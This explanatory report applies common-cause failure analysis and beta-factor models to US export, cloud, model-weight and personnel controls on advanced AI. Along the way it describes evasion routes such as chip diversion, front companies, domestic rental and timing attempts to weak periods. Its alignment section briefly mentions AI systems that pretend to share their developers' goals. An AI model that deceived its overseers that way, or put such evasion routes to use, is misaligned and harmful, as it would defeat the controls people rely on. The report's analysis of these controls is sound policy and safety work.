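# Shared causes of failure in chip, cloud, model-weight and personnel controls on AI

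## What are the four kinds of control, and what is a shared cause of failure?

Controls on advanced AI are rules and safeguards that limit who can build or run the most capable AI systems. Most come from the United States, where Nvidia and its rivals design most of the chips for these systems and many leading developers work. The US government says it wants to keep foreign adversaries, above all China, from using American computing technology to threaten US national security. AI companies add their own safeguards, partly for the same reason and partly to protect products that were expensive to develop.

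A developer trains a large AI model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, using far less hardware than training required.

A company in China that wants a model of this class can buy chips and train one, rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, copy the weights of another company's finished model, or hire people who know how such models are built. Chip, cloud, weight and personnel controls each obstruct one of these routes. The routes overlap, since stolen weights still need chips to run on and chips are of little use without skilled engineers, but a company that finds one route closed will try the others. How much a control protects therefore depends on whether the others still work when it fails.

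### The four controls in December 2026

Chip controls restrict the sale and onward transfer of the most powerful AI processors and the servers that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The companies that make, sell and ship the chips do most of the daily checking. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to supply about 40 countries, as well as any company, wherever it operated, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement covered these companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS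 Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related recipients.

Exporters can still sell chips that require a licence if officials approve the sale. Under BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials have since January reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, provided the exporter meets certain security conditions. The control fails when chips reach a buyer without the required licence. Usually a trader in a third country orders them and passes them on, which export officials call diversion.

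Cloud controls restrict remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. The customer rents raw computing power, not hardware or access to a finished model. BIS applies these controls through chip suppliers and data-centre operators, and the November 2026 rule is the first to set a general licence threshold for remote access. BIS (2026) announced it as a rule on "super intelligence" chips. US official documents now use that term in place of "AI", with no change in meaning, after an executive order that MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* describes.

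The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), meaning the sum over all the chips concerned. TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, calculated as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations times the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts an Nvidia H100 at 15,832 units, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, as do 223 of the newer B300. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than this amount of computing power. The control might fail if a Chinese developer trained a large model through a front company whose true owner the data centre never discovered.

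The legal position of weights has changed twice in two years. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the classification covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but excluded models with published weights and closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not think any model qualified yet. Export to any country would have required a licence, and officials would have started from a presumption of refusal for all but a short list of allies.

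Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, written before its removal, warned that the Commerce Department could revive it without notice. A new rule ended that possibility on 19 November 2026. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and deleted 4E091, the export control on model weights, which had never been enforced. It also deleted the provision that had extended 4E091 to weights trained abroad.

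Control of model weights now depends mainly on the security of the companies that hold them and on criminal law against theft and hacking. Some export controls still apply. For H200-class sales to China, the January 2026 licensing rule requires, among other things, that cloud companies receiving the chips commit not to transfer weights trained on them (National Law Review). The Commerce Department has also shown that it will act against a single developer by letter. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could access two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the requirement on 30 June (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). That order covered the models and access to them, which is broader than possession of the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major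 Questions Remain*, observes that the weights of leading US models stay in the United States while companies sell the models' capabilities worldwide through cloud services.

A model-weight control fails when a copy of the weights leaves the company without permission, whether an outsider breaks in or an employee takes it. The company still has its own copy, so it may not notice the loss, and it has no way to recover the other copy.

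Personnel controls are a patchwork. They limit what people with know-how may learn, take abroad or hand to a new employer, and they draw on separate bodies of law:

- Deemed-export licences. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so an employer may need a BIS licence to let an engineer work on it.
- Visas. The State Department and the immigration authorities decide which foreign researchers may enter the country to study or work.
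- Trade-secret law. Companies can sue, and federal prosecutors can bring charges, when someone takes confidential technical information.

The letter to Anthropic shows how far deemed-export controls can reach. According to the text printed in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the licence requirement covered deemed exports and any foreign person "wherever located". Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States; a second letter exempted them two weeks later for Mythos 5. Deemed-export licences apply only to technology that the EAR control. Deleting 4E091 therefore also removed any deemed-export duty attached to it, so parts of two controls had depended on one entry in the regulations.

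Personnel controls fail when an engineer takes protected knowledge to an employer the rules were meant to exclude. Such failures are hard to detect because a training method can be carried in memory and, unlike a missing server, will not show up in an inventory check. The law also does not forbid people from using their general skills in a new job.

### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers, led by the nuclear industry, have studied shared causes of failure since the 1970s. An operator may install a second safety device in case the first fails, but the second helps only if it does not fail together with the first. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more safeguards from a single shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen say in their university lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that the field has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades, but the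 definitions they collect agree on this core. Several add that the failures must occur at or near the same time.

Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of two pressure sensors connected to a pipe through the same tap. If one sensor breaks, the other still gives warning, but if solids plug the tap, both fail at once. They divide a shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault (here the solids), and a coupling factor, which is the feature that exposes several items to that fault (here the shared tap). The typical coupling factors they list include shared software, procedures, maintenance staff and location. For AI controls, the coupling factor could be a shared agency, a shared supplier, or one employee with access to everything.

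The May 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule is a small, real example of failure from a shared cause. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, the rule combined the control on weights with a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and limits on where approved data-centre operators could place their computing power. The head of BIS stopped all of these together with a single instruction to his enforcement officials. That instruction was the root cause, and the coupling factor was that all the provisions were in one rule under one agency. In this technical sense, a control has failed once it no longer restricts what it was written to restrict, even if officials withdrew it deliberately because they thought it was a bad rule.

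The example shows the mechanism clearly, because the provisions stopped on the same day and for the same reason. It is weaker evidence of lost protection. The provisions did not yet bind anyone, BIS had doubted that any model met the threshold for weights, and the older chip licences for China and most of the Middle East stayed in force.

Some common causes act more slowly. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish a sudden shock from a rise in stress, such as heat or humidity, that wears down several components over time. The instruction of May 2025 was a shock. A slow cause might be a shortage of investigators at an enforcement agency, which makes chip and cloud checks laxer over many months, so that nobody can say when either failed.

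### Cascades and gaps

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition of common-cause failure, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive, explicitly excludes cascades. It requires each item to fail directly from the shared cause, not because another item failed first.

Suppose a trader diverts a thousand H100s to a data centre that the seller has never heard of, so the chip control fails. The cloud control relies largely on the seller to find out whom the data centre serves, but this seller believes the chips are somewhere else and questions the wrong operator. A Chinese developer then rents the diverted chips without any check, so the failure of the chip control has caused the cloud control to fail too. The two failures would instead have a shared cause if one corrupt manager had approved both the false shipping papers and the false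 customer records.

The two kinds of failure need different repairs. In the cascade, a better check on shipments would have prevented both controls from failing, but in a common-cause failure, strengthening one control does not protect the other. Even perfect checks on chip shipments would not have kept the control on model weights in force in May 2025.

A gap is a route that no control covered, so no control failed. Until November 2026, the usual example was rented computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy advanced chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*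 (2026) calls this a "gap".

BIS now disputes part of that description. It says a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the real purchaser of the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. If BIS is right, some of those rentals were violations that nobody pursued, and so were failures rather than gaps. National Law Review openly mocks the claim as a prohibition discovered after the fact, and the claim does fit poorly with the earlier advice. Rentals to smaller customers, who neither bought the chips nor used more than half of a data centre's computing power, are still better described as a gap.

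The new rule still contains a clearer case. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but chips in a data centre in Texas have not left the United States. A Chinese company therefore needs no licence under the rule to rent any number of them.

A failure can become a gap over time. The weight control failed in May 2025, when it still existed but BIS chose not to apply it. Since it was deleted in November 2026, no weight-specific licence rule has applied to a company that chooses to send its own weights abroad, though a thief who copies the same weights still has to get past the company's security.

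### Independence from a named cause

A safeguard is an independent backup with respect to a named cause if it still works when that cause has disabled the safeguard it backs up. This is narrower than the definition in probability theory, where two safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. The narrower definition is more useful because almost no pair of real safeguards meets the probabilistic standard for every possible cause.

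For example, one of the pressure sensors could be replaced with a mechanical gauge that needs no electricity, with both instruments left on the same tap. The gauge would then be an independent backup against a power cut, but not against a plugged tap.

Whether two AI controls fail together also depends on the cause. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the locks, passwords and monitoring that AI companies use to guard their weights kept working, so company security was independent of the export control with respect to that decision. But company security and the personnel controls on know-how may both fail because of one trusted engineer who has authorised access to the weights and knows how the model was trained. Careless identity checks at a data centre can defeat the cloud control while the rules on chip shipments keep working, but a decision by BIS to stop enforcing its rules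 would disable both.

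## How much protection is lost when failures are linked?

Nuclear engineers faced this question early because a reactor's safety depends on duplicated equipment. If a cooling pump fails to start one time in a hundred, and pumps fail independently, two pumps fail together one time in ten thousand and three pumps one time in a million. *Common Cause Failures*, a set of engineering notes from the University of Pisa, says experience and common sense both suggest that a designer cannot reach any level of safety just by adding pumps, as this calculation implies. One simple remedy is a cut-off, the lowest chance of failure that an analyst will assign to a type of system, however many duplicates it contains. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's safety directorate drew up a guide to such cut-offs from the records of nuclear and industrial plants.

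A cut-off keeps the figures believable but does not explain where the limit comes from. Rausand and Lundteigen date the first guideline on modelling shared causes to 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its *Reactor Safety Study*. That year K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model, which is perhaps still the most common method across industries. Engineers in other sectors followed the nuclear industry, including the process-safety engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for oil, gas and chemical plants. Almost every standard for such systems now requires designers to allow for common-cause failures.

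### The beta-factor model

The beta factor, written β, is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause which also disables the others. Fleming split each safeguard's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect one safeguard alone, and the second covers failures from a shared cause. The same split works for p, the probability that a safeguard fails when someone tries to get past it. All n safeguards fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each of them happens to fail by itself:

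P(all n fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

The formula ignores the very small chance that both things happen at once. Only the second term shrinks as n grows.

If four safeguards each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all four fail with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. If instead just a tenth of each safeguard's failure probability comes from a cause that disables all four (β = 0.1), the shared part is 0.01 and the independent part is 0.09, so the probability that all four fail is 0.01 + 0.09⁴, or about 0.0101. That is roughly 100 times higher, and about the same as for two independent safeguards. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI controls.

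A fifth safeguard of the same kind hardly helps, lowering the probability that all the safeguards fail from about 0.0101 to about 0.0100. This calculation leaves aside the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that redundancy can backfire. The table gives the results for other values of β.

| β | All four safeguards fail | All five safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
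| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| 0.3 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| 1 (perfectly linked) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A β of 0.001 doubles the chance that all four controls fail. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, makes the same point about two barriers, where even a comparatively small common-cause term can dominate when independent failures are rare.

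Improving the safeguards one by one may therefore achieve little. Suppose engineers halve the independent part of every safeguard's failure probability, from 0.09 to 0.045, and leave the shared cause alone. The chance that all four fail stays at about 0.0100. If they halve the shared part instead, it drops to about 0.0051. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, engineers can reduce the shared part by making the root cause rarer or by removing coupling factors. They can remove coupling factors by separating the safeguards, using different types of equipment and keeping the design simple enough to spot hidden links.

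When safeguards are linked, finding that one has failed also makes it more likely that the others have. If an inspector finds that one of four independent safeguards has failed, the chance that the other three have all failed is 0.001. With β at 0.1, it is about 0.1. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how risk software for nuclear plants adjusts for this. When operators find a pump out of service and cannot exclude a shared cause, the software raises the estimated chance that the related pumps are affected. It lowers the estimate once the operators have tested those pumps.

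### Bounds, and causes that disable only some safeguards

Even if β is unknown, the probability that all four safeguards fail must lie between 0 and 0.1, however their failures are linked. It cannot exceed 0.1 because all four can fail together only when the first one fails, which happens a tenth of the time. It reaches 0.1 if they always fail together, in which case three of the four add no protection. It is 0 if all four never fail at once, for example because officials always tighten one control when they notice that another is weak. If the failures are independent, the probability is 0.0001, which is very close to the best case. If the safeguards differ in quality, the upper limit is the failure probability of the best one.

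The beta-factor model cannot represent a shared cause that disables two safeguards and spares the rest, although Rausand and Lundteigen note that practical experience includes many such cases. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF's method therefore multiplies the shared part by a correction factor based on expert judgement. The factor is 0.3 when all four of four safeguards must fail and 0.2 when all five of five must. In the worked example, this lowers the chance that all four fail from 0.0101 to about 0.0031. With a fifth safeguard, the chance that all five fail is about 0.0020. The beta-factor model therefore understates the value of an extra safeguard, although the gain is still much smaller than the tenfold improvement that independence would bring.

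Shared causes can account for most of the risk that all safeguards fail together, even if they seldom disable every one. Rausand and Lundteigen give an example in which three safety devices at a plant are exposed to random shocks, and each shock has a 20% chance of disabling any given device. Only one shock in 125 disables all three, but with the failure rates they assume, those shocks account for about 94% of the chance that all three devices are out of action when needed.

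### When a single failure is enough

If an adversary needs only one of the four safeguards to fail, linkage reduces the adversary's chances. With independent safeguards, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. It falls slightly, to about 0.32, with β at 0.1, and to 0.1 with perfect linkage. The average number of failures is 0.4 in every case, but linkage gathers them into fewer occasions, so more safeguards tend to be down at once when any fail.

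Someone trying to evade AI controls sometimes has to get past only one of them and sometimes more than one. A Chinese developer who wants to train a large model can use either smuggled or rented chips, so a shared cause that defeats both the chip and cloud controls does little more harm than the failure of one. But someone who steals model weights and has no suitable hardware must also get past the chip or cloud controls. These controls back up the security of the weights, and a shared cause of failure can remove most of the protection they seemed to add.

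### Where beta values come from

Engineers estimate β from plant records, checklists or expert judgement. According to the NRC, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search US nuclear plant operators' event reports and equipment records for failures with a shared cause, then code them in a database from which they can estimate the parameters. The University of Pisa's *Common Cause Failures* gives a β of 0.15 for pumps in US reactors and between 0.01 and 0.1 for other components.

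New designs have no failure record, so process-safety engineers often estimate β with a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the international standard IEC 61508 contains one with 37 questions. Twenty concern physical design, such as whether duplicated devices are physically separated and of different types. The rest cover analysis, human factors and the environment. Each "yes" earns points, and the total determines β, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the controllers that process signals and from 1% to 10% for sensors and equipment such as valves. An older checklist, proposed by Humphreys in 1987, allows a wider range, from 0.1% to 30%. It weights operating procedures most heavily, ahead of the physical separation of equipment.

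The 0.1 in the worked example is therefore at the top of the IEC range but below the value for reactor pumps. All of these figures are less certain than they look. Rausand and Lundteigen list complaints that many of the IEC questions are ambiguous, that the standard does not explain its scores and that fixing one or two weaknesses leaves β unchanged. Values from plant data are also open to dispute, and the NRC warns that model uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. The NRC still uses these estimates to judge how serious an inspection finding is, and has found that a raised potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to that judgement.

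The hardest problem is applying a known β from one system to another. An engineer who does this must assume that the new plant will behave like the old ones, which the Pisa notes call the "crucial assumption". The standard models also treat linked components as identical. Bäckström and colleagues point out that engineers with unlike components must either pretend they are alike or use a different model. An export licence, a password system and a visa interview are much less alike than any two pumps, so values from industrial equipment are not a reliable guide to the links between AI controls. Still, those values show that even equipment duplicated for safety rarely has a β low enough to ignore.

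### Separate teams, the same mistakes

Different organisations run many of the AI controls, but that does not guarantee that the controls will fail independently. Software engineers once made a similar assumption about independence when they proposed that several teams write the same critical program separately and that the finished versions vote on each result. The versions would outvote an error unless most of them went wrong on the same input.

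*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

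The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas the statistics Knight and Leveson report imply about 126 if failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. All the shared faults they analysed appeared at both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers at limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

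Redundancy still helped a good deal, even though failures were linked. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004, about 18 times lower, for groups of three that decide by majority. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been several hundred times lower, judging by the failure counts in the original paper. Critics had attributed the linked failures to casual programming methods. A NASA-led group that included one of those critics then repeated the test with 20 programs from four universities and a more formal development method, and it also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

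Two recent experiments replaced the students with AI systems. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reused the 1986 specification and obtained 48 acceptable programs from AI coding tools. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs in different languages and from different companies' tools made the same geometrical mistake. Majority voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the gain expected from independent failures, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%, so changing supplier helped but left the failures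 far from independent.

These experiments suggest that organisations that never speak to each other can still fail together if they work from the same instructions and find the same part of the task difficult. For example, five data-centre companies that check customers against the same published list would all accept a front company that is missing from it. The experiments don't show how large this effect would be for AI controls, because they used small programs and random inputs, and Knight and Leveson confined their conclusion to the one problem they had set.

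### Shared failures among AI alignment techniques

The closest study of this question in AI safety, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), covers alignment techniques, which developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. It begins with an example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated.

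The paper then compares seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a system that pretends to share its developers' goals. The techniques that fit most easily into current training methods, including training on human ratings and on ratings from another AI system, share almost all of their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a system draws dangerous general lessons from its alignment training. However, two of the techniques have largely complementary weaknesses: debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal workings.

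Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. The worked example supports this conclusion. Adding a fifth safeguard with p = 0.1 and the same shared cause leaves the probability of total failure at 0.0100, while adding one that fails 30% of the time but is unaffected by the shared cause lowers it to about 0.0030. This reasoning applies to any set of safeguards that back one another up, including chip, cloud, weight and personnel controls. So does the method of listing which conditions would defeat each safeguard.

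Dung and Mai's findings do not carry over to these controls, because they explicitly leave out governance controls and study failures in which AI systems cause harm, not ones in which people evade rules. The entries in their table are also judgements based on theory and published research, and they call these judgements exploratory and uncertain. The table has no failure rates, so even for alignment techniques it shows where a β might be high but does not give its value.

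### Controls without a failure record

The main objection to using this model for AI controls is that nobody has the data to estimate its parameters. A nuclear regulator can count how often pumps were supposed to start and how often they did, but nobody knows how many people have tried to smuggle chips or copy model weights, and some who succeeded presumably went undetected. The rules also change too quickly for a record to build up. By early December 2026, the remote-access threshold was about two weeks old, and the export control on model weights had been deleted without BIS ever enforcing it.

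More time would not be enough to prove that joint failure is very rare. To show with 95% confidence that four safeguards fail together no more than once in 10,000 attempts, an analyst would need to observe about 30,000 attempts without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA about software that must almost never fail. They found that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to take it as given.

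Unlike the plugged tap in the pressure-sensor example, a smuggler can choose when to act and can look for a weakness that several controls share. Suppose, again for illustration, that four controls are all weak during the same tenth of the time, perhaps because an agency has lost many of its investigators. Each control fails with probability 0.55 during that period and 0.05 otherwise, which averages out at 0.1. Within each period, the failures are independent. An adversary who tries at a random moment defeats all four with probability 0.009, about 90 times the figure for full independence. An adversary who knows when the controls are weak, and waits until then, defeats them with probability 0.09.

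So a figure such as 0.0101 should not appear in any official estimate of how well AI controls work. The model can still help to rank causes, because ranking requires much less information. Bäckström and colleagues describe this as one of its ordinary uses in nuclear plants, where engineers decide what to improve by calculating how much each component contributes to the overall risk. They warn that giving redundancy full credit hides real dangers, and that giving it none makes it impossible to set priorities.

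Suppose there is a 5% chance that a cause which disables three of four controls is present when an adversary makes an attempt. The fourth control must still fail by itself, which has probability p = 0.1, so this cause contributes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the probability of total failure. A cause that disables all four controls contributes 0.01 even if its chance is only 1%, so it deserves more attention. The order would be the same if an analyst put that chance at 2% or 0.6%, though a large enough error could reverse it. Each control that a cause does not disable cuts its contribution tenfold, so knowing how many controls a cause disables often matters more than estimating its likelihood precisely. A cause also deserves a higher place than its average frequency suggests if an adversary can bring it about, as with the bribery of an employee, or can see it coming, as with an announcement that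 enforcement will stop.

Researchers can often establish which components a single cause could affect, even without failure data. *Common Cause Failures* describes a table that lists components along the top and features they might share, such as location, manufacturer and maintenance procedure, down the side. If two components have the same entry in a row, one cause may disable both. For AI controls, the features would include the agency that enforces each rule, the statute that authorises it, the companies that carry out the checks and the employees who have access. Most of this information is in public records.

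## How much of the US regime depends on one agency and one statute?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the government permanent authority over exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. BIS exercises most of that authority through the EAR. Four restrictions that matter for advanced AI depend on this one agency and Act: those on chips, chipmaking machines, remote access abroad and deemed exports.

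BIS does nearly all the work of controlling chip exports, although other departments can object to its licensing decisions through interagency committees. Peters (2026), the BIS official in charge of enforcement, told a House subcommittee that the bureau handles both civil and criminal enforcement of dual-use export law. BIS can fine a company on its own, but only Justice Department prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

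The Bureau of Industry and Security also controls chipmaking tools, the machines that a factory needs to produce advanced chips. It introduced the current restrictions in October 2022, in the same rule as the controls on advanced chips. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the tool controls, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) revised both sets. The tool controls support the chip controls over the long run, because a country that can make its own advanced chips has no need to smuggle them.

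BIS has little or no part in the security of weights, visa decisions or trade-secret cases.

| Restriction | Who sets the rule | Who gives permission | Who investigates or prosecutes | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | BIS | BIS | BIS, Justice Department | Export Control Reform Act |
| Chipmaking tools | BIS | BIS | BIS, Justice Department | Export Control Reform Act |
| Remote access abroad | BIS | BIS | BIS, Justice Department | Export Control Reform Act |
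| Deemed exports | BIS | BIS | BIS, Justice Department | Export Control Reform Act |
| Security of weights | The AI company | The AI company | The company, then the FBI and Justice Department | Contracts; hacking and trade-secret law |
| Visas | Congress, State Department, immigration authorities | State Department | Immigration authorities | Immigration and Nationality Act |
| Trade secrets | Congress and state legislatures | The owner of the secret | The owner in civil court; the FBI and Justice Department | Federal and state trade-secret law |

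If BIS stopped working, the chip and cloud controls and part of the personnel controls would fail. A Chinese developer could buy advanced chips or rent them abroad with little to fear from the export rules, and an American employer could share controlled technology with foreign staff unchecked. Company security, visa interviews and trade-secret prosecutions would continue, but company security would lose its main backup.

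The statute is easier to replace than the agency. When the Export Administration Act expired in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep the EAR in force until Congress passed the 2018 Act. If BIS lost its trained licensing officers or investigators, emergency powers would not replace them.

### The remote-access rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gave BIS much more work. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the drafting, but BIS issued the rule and has to handle licensing and enforcement under it.

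The rule covers advanced data-centre chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, according to a briefing in National Law Review (2026). A supplier that wants to send covered hardware to a foreign data centre must find out how much computing power the data centre provides, or will provide, to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. If the total is above 12 million units of TPP, the supplier needs a licence.

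*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, a National Law Review article, equates this threshold with about 750 H100 chips, or with five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each. The new limit is less than half the 26.9 million units a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive without a licence, although it counts access to chips, not shipments.

The limit is tight for a developer who wants to train a very large model. TPP counts operations in trillions per second, so at 16 bits, a common setting for training, 12 million TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that speed, it would take roughly four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for the deleted control on weights. Real training runs would take longer because they never reach a chip's peak speed. The limit leaves much more room for training smaller models and running finished ones.

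A developer might try to stay under the threshold by renting from several data centres. BIS therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole. The link can be digital and doesn't require a dedicated cable between the buildings. This should catch most attempts to train one large model across several sites, since the sites have to exchange data throughout training. The rule is less effective against a company that runs copies of a finished model at unconnected sites, because the copies don't need to communicate.

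The licence requirement applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which under the EAR includes awareness that such use is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. According to Holland & Knight, a supplier also has to consider whether an innocent-looking customer is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one.

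The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers later rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorisation. Whoever possesses the chips is then responsible, even if someone else imported them. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres that American companies operate.

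Data centres that already served such customers when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. The only notable exception covers computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends on the destination, not on how the buyer uses the chips. BIS considers these countries a higher diversion risk. When it reviews an application, it weighs the strength of the country's export controls and the country's cooperation with BIS investigators. Suppliers that use the exception for US-headquartered recipients must send BIS monthly reports identifying the parties, their ultimate parents, the products, quantities and TPP. Holland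 & Knight counts the United Arab Emirates as a sixth destination, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies.

The rule also restricts a third route, in which a Chinese company designs its own chip and has a foreign factory make it. BIS removed two ways for factories to show that an advanced chip was not a controlled data-centre chip. This one rule therefore tightened the controls on smuggling, rental and foreign manufacture, and BIS can still revise all of it after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

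### Why the cloud control depends on the chip control

BIS has authority over the advanced AI chips in a Malaysian data centre, but no general power over the company that rents out the computers. Although most of these chips are made in Taiwan, BIS claims jurisdiction over them through the Advanced Computing Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers certain foreign-made chips produced with American technology. The chips stay under that jurisdiction when a manufacturer builds them into a foreign-made server, so the data centre needs BIS's permission.

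The chip and cloud controls use the same technical definition of an advanced chip, a coupling factor that would remain even if different officials ran them. If BIS raised the performance level at which that definition begins, perhaps to help American exporters, every chip below the new level would leave both controls on the same day. If a mistake in the definition let a manufacturer design a powerful chip that fell just outside it, Chinese companies could both buy and rent that chip.

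The cloud control also does not cover a data centre that uses only chips outside US jurisdiction. At present this gap is of little use to anyone who wants the most powerful hardware. BIS has tried to narrow it by warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" the EAR, as reported in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. If Chinese manufacturers caught up, the gap would grow and the chip control would lose much of its purpose.

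### Does the statute reach computing services?

The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A company that rents out computing power does none of these in the everyday sense, because the chips stay in place and the customer receives only results. BIS once advised that such services fell outside the EAR, as the first section described.

BIS also added to the doubt by asking Congress for a power before announcing that it already had it. WilmerHale reports that the agency had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress described as an expansion of authority under the 2018 Act. The bill has not become law. But courts are usually cautious about reading much into a failed bill, since legislators may reject or neglect one for many reasons, including a belief that it is unnecessary.

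In BIS's defence, the rule formally controls hardware. It requires a licence to send chips to a certain kind of user, and BIS has long restricted exports according to how the recipient will use them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's description of the control as "a logical extension of existing controls".

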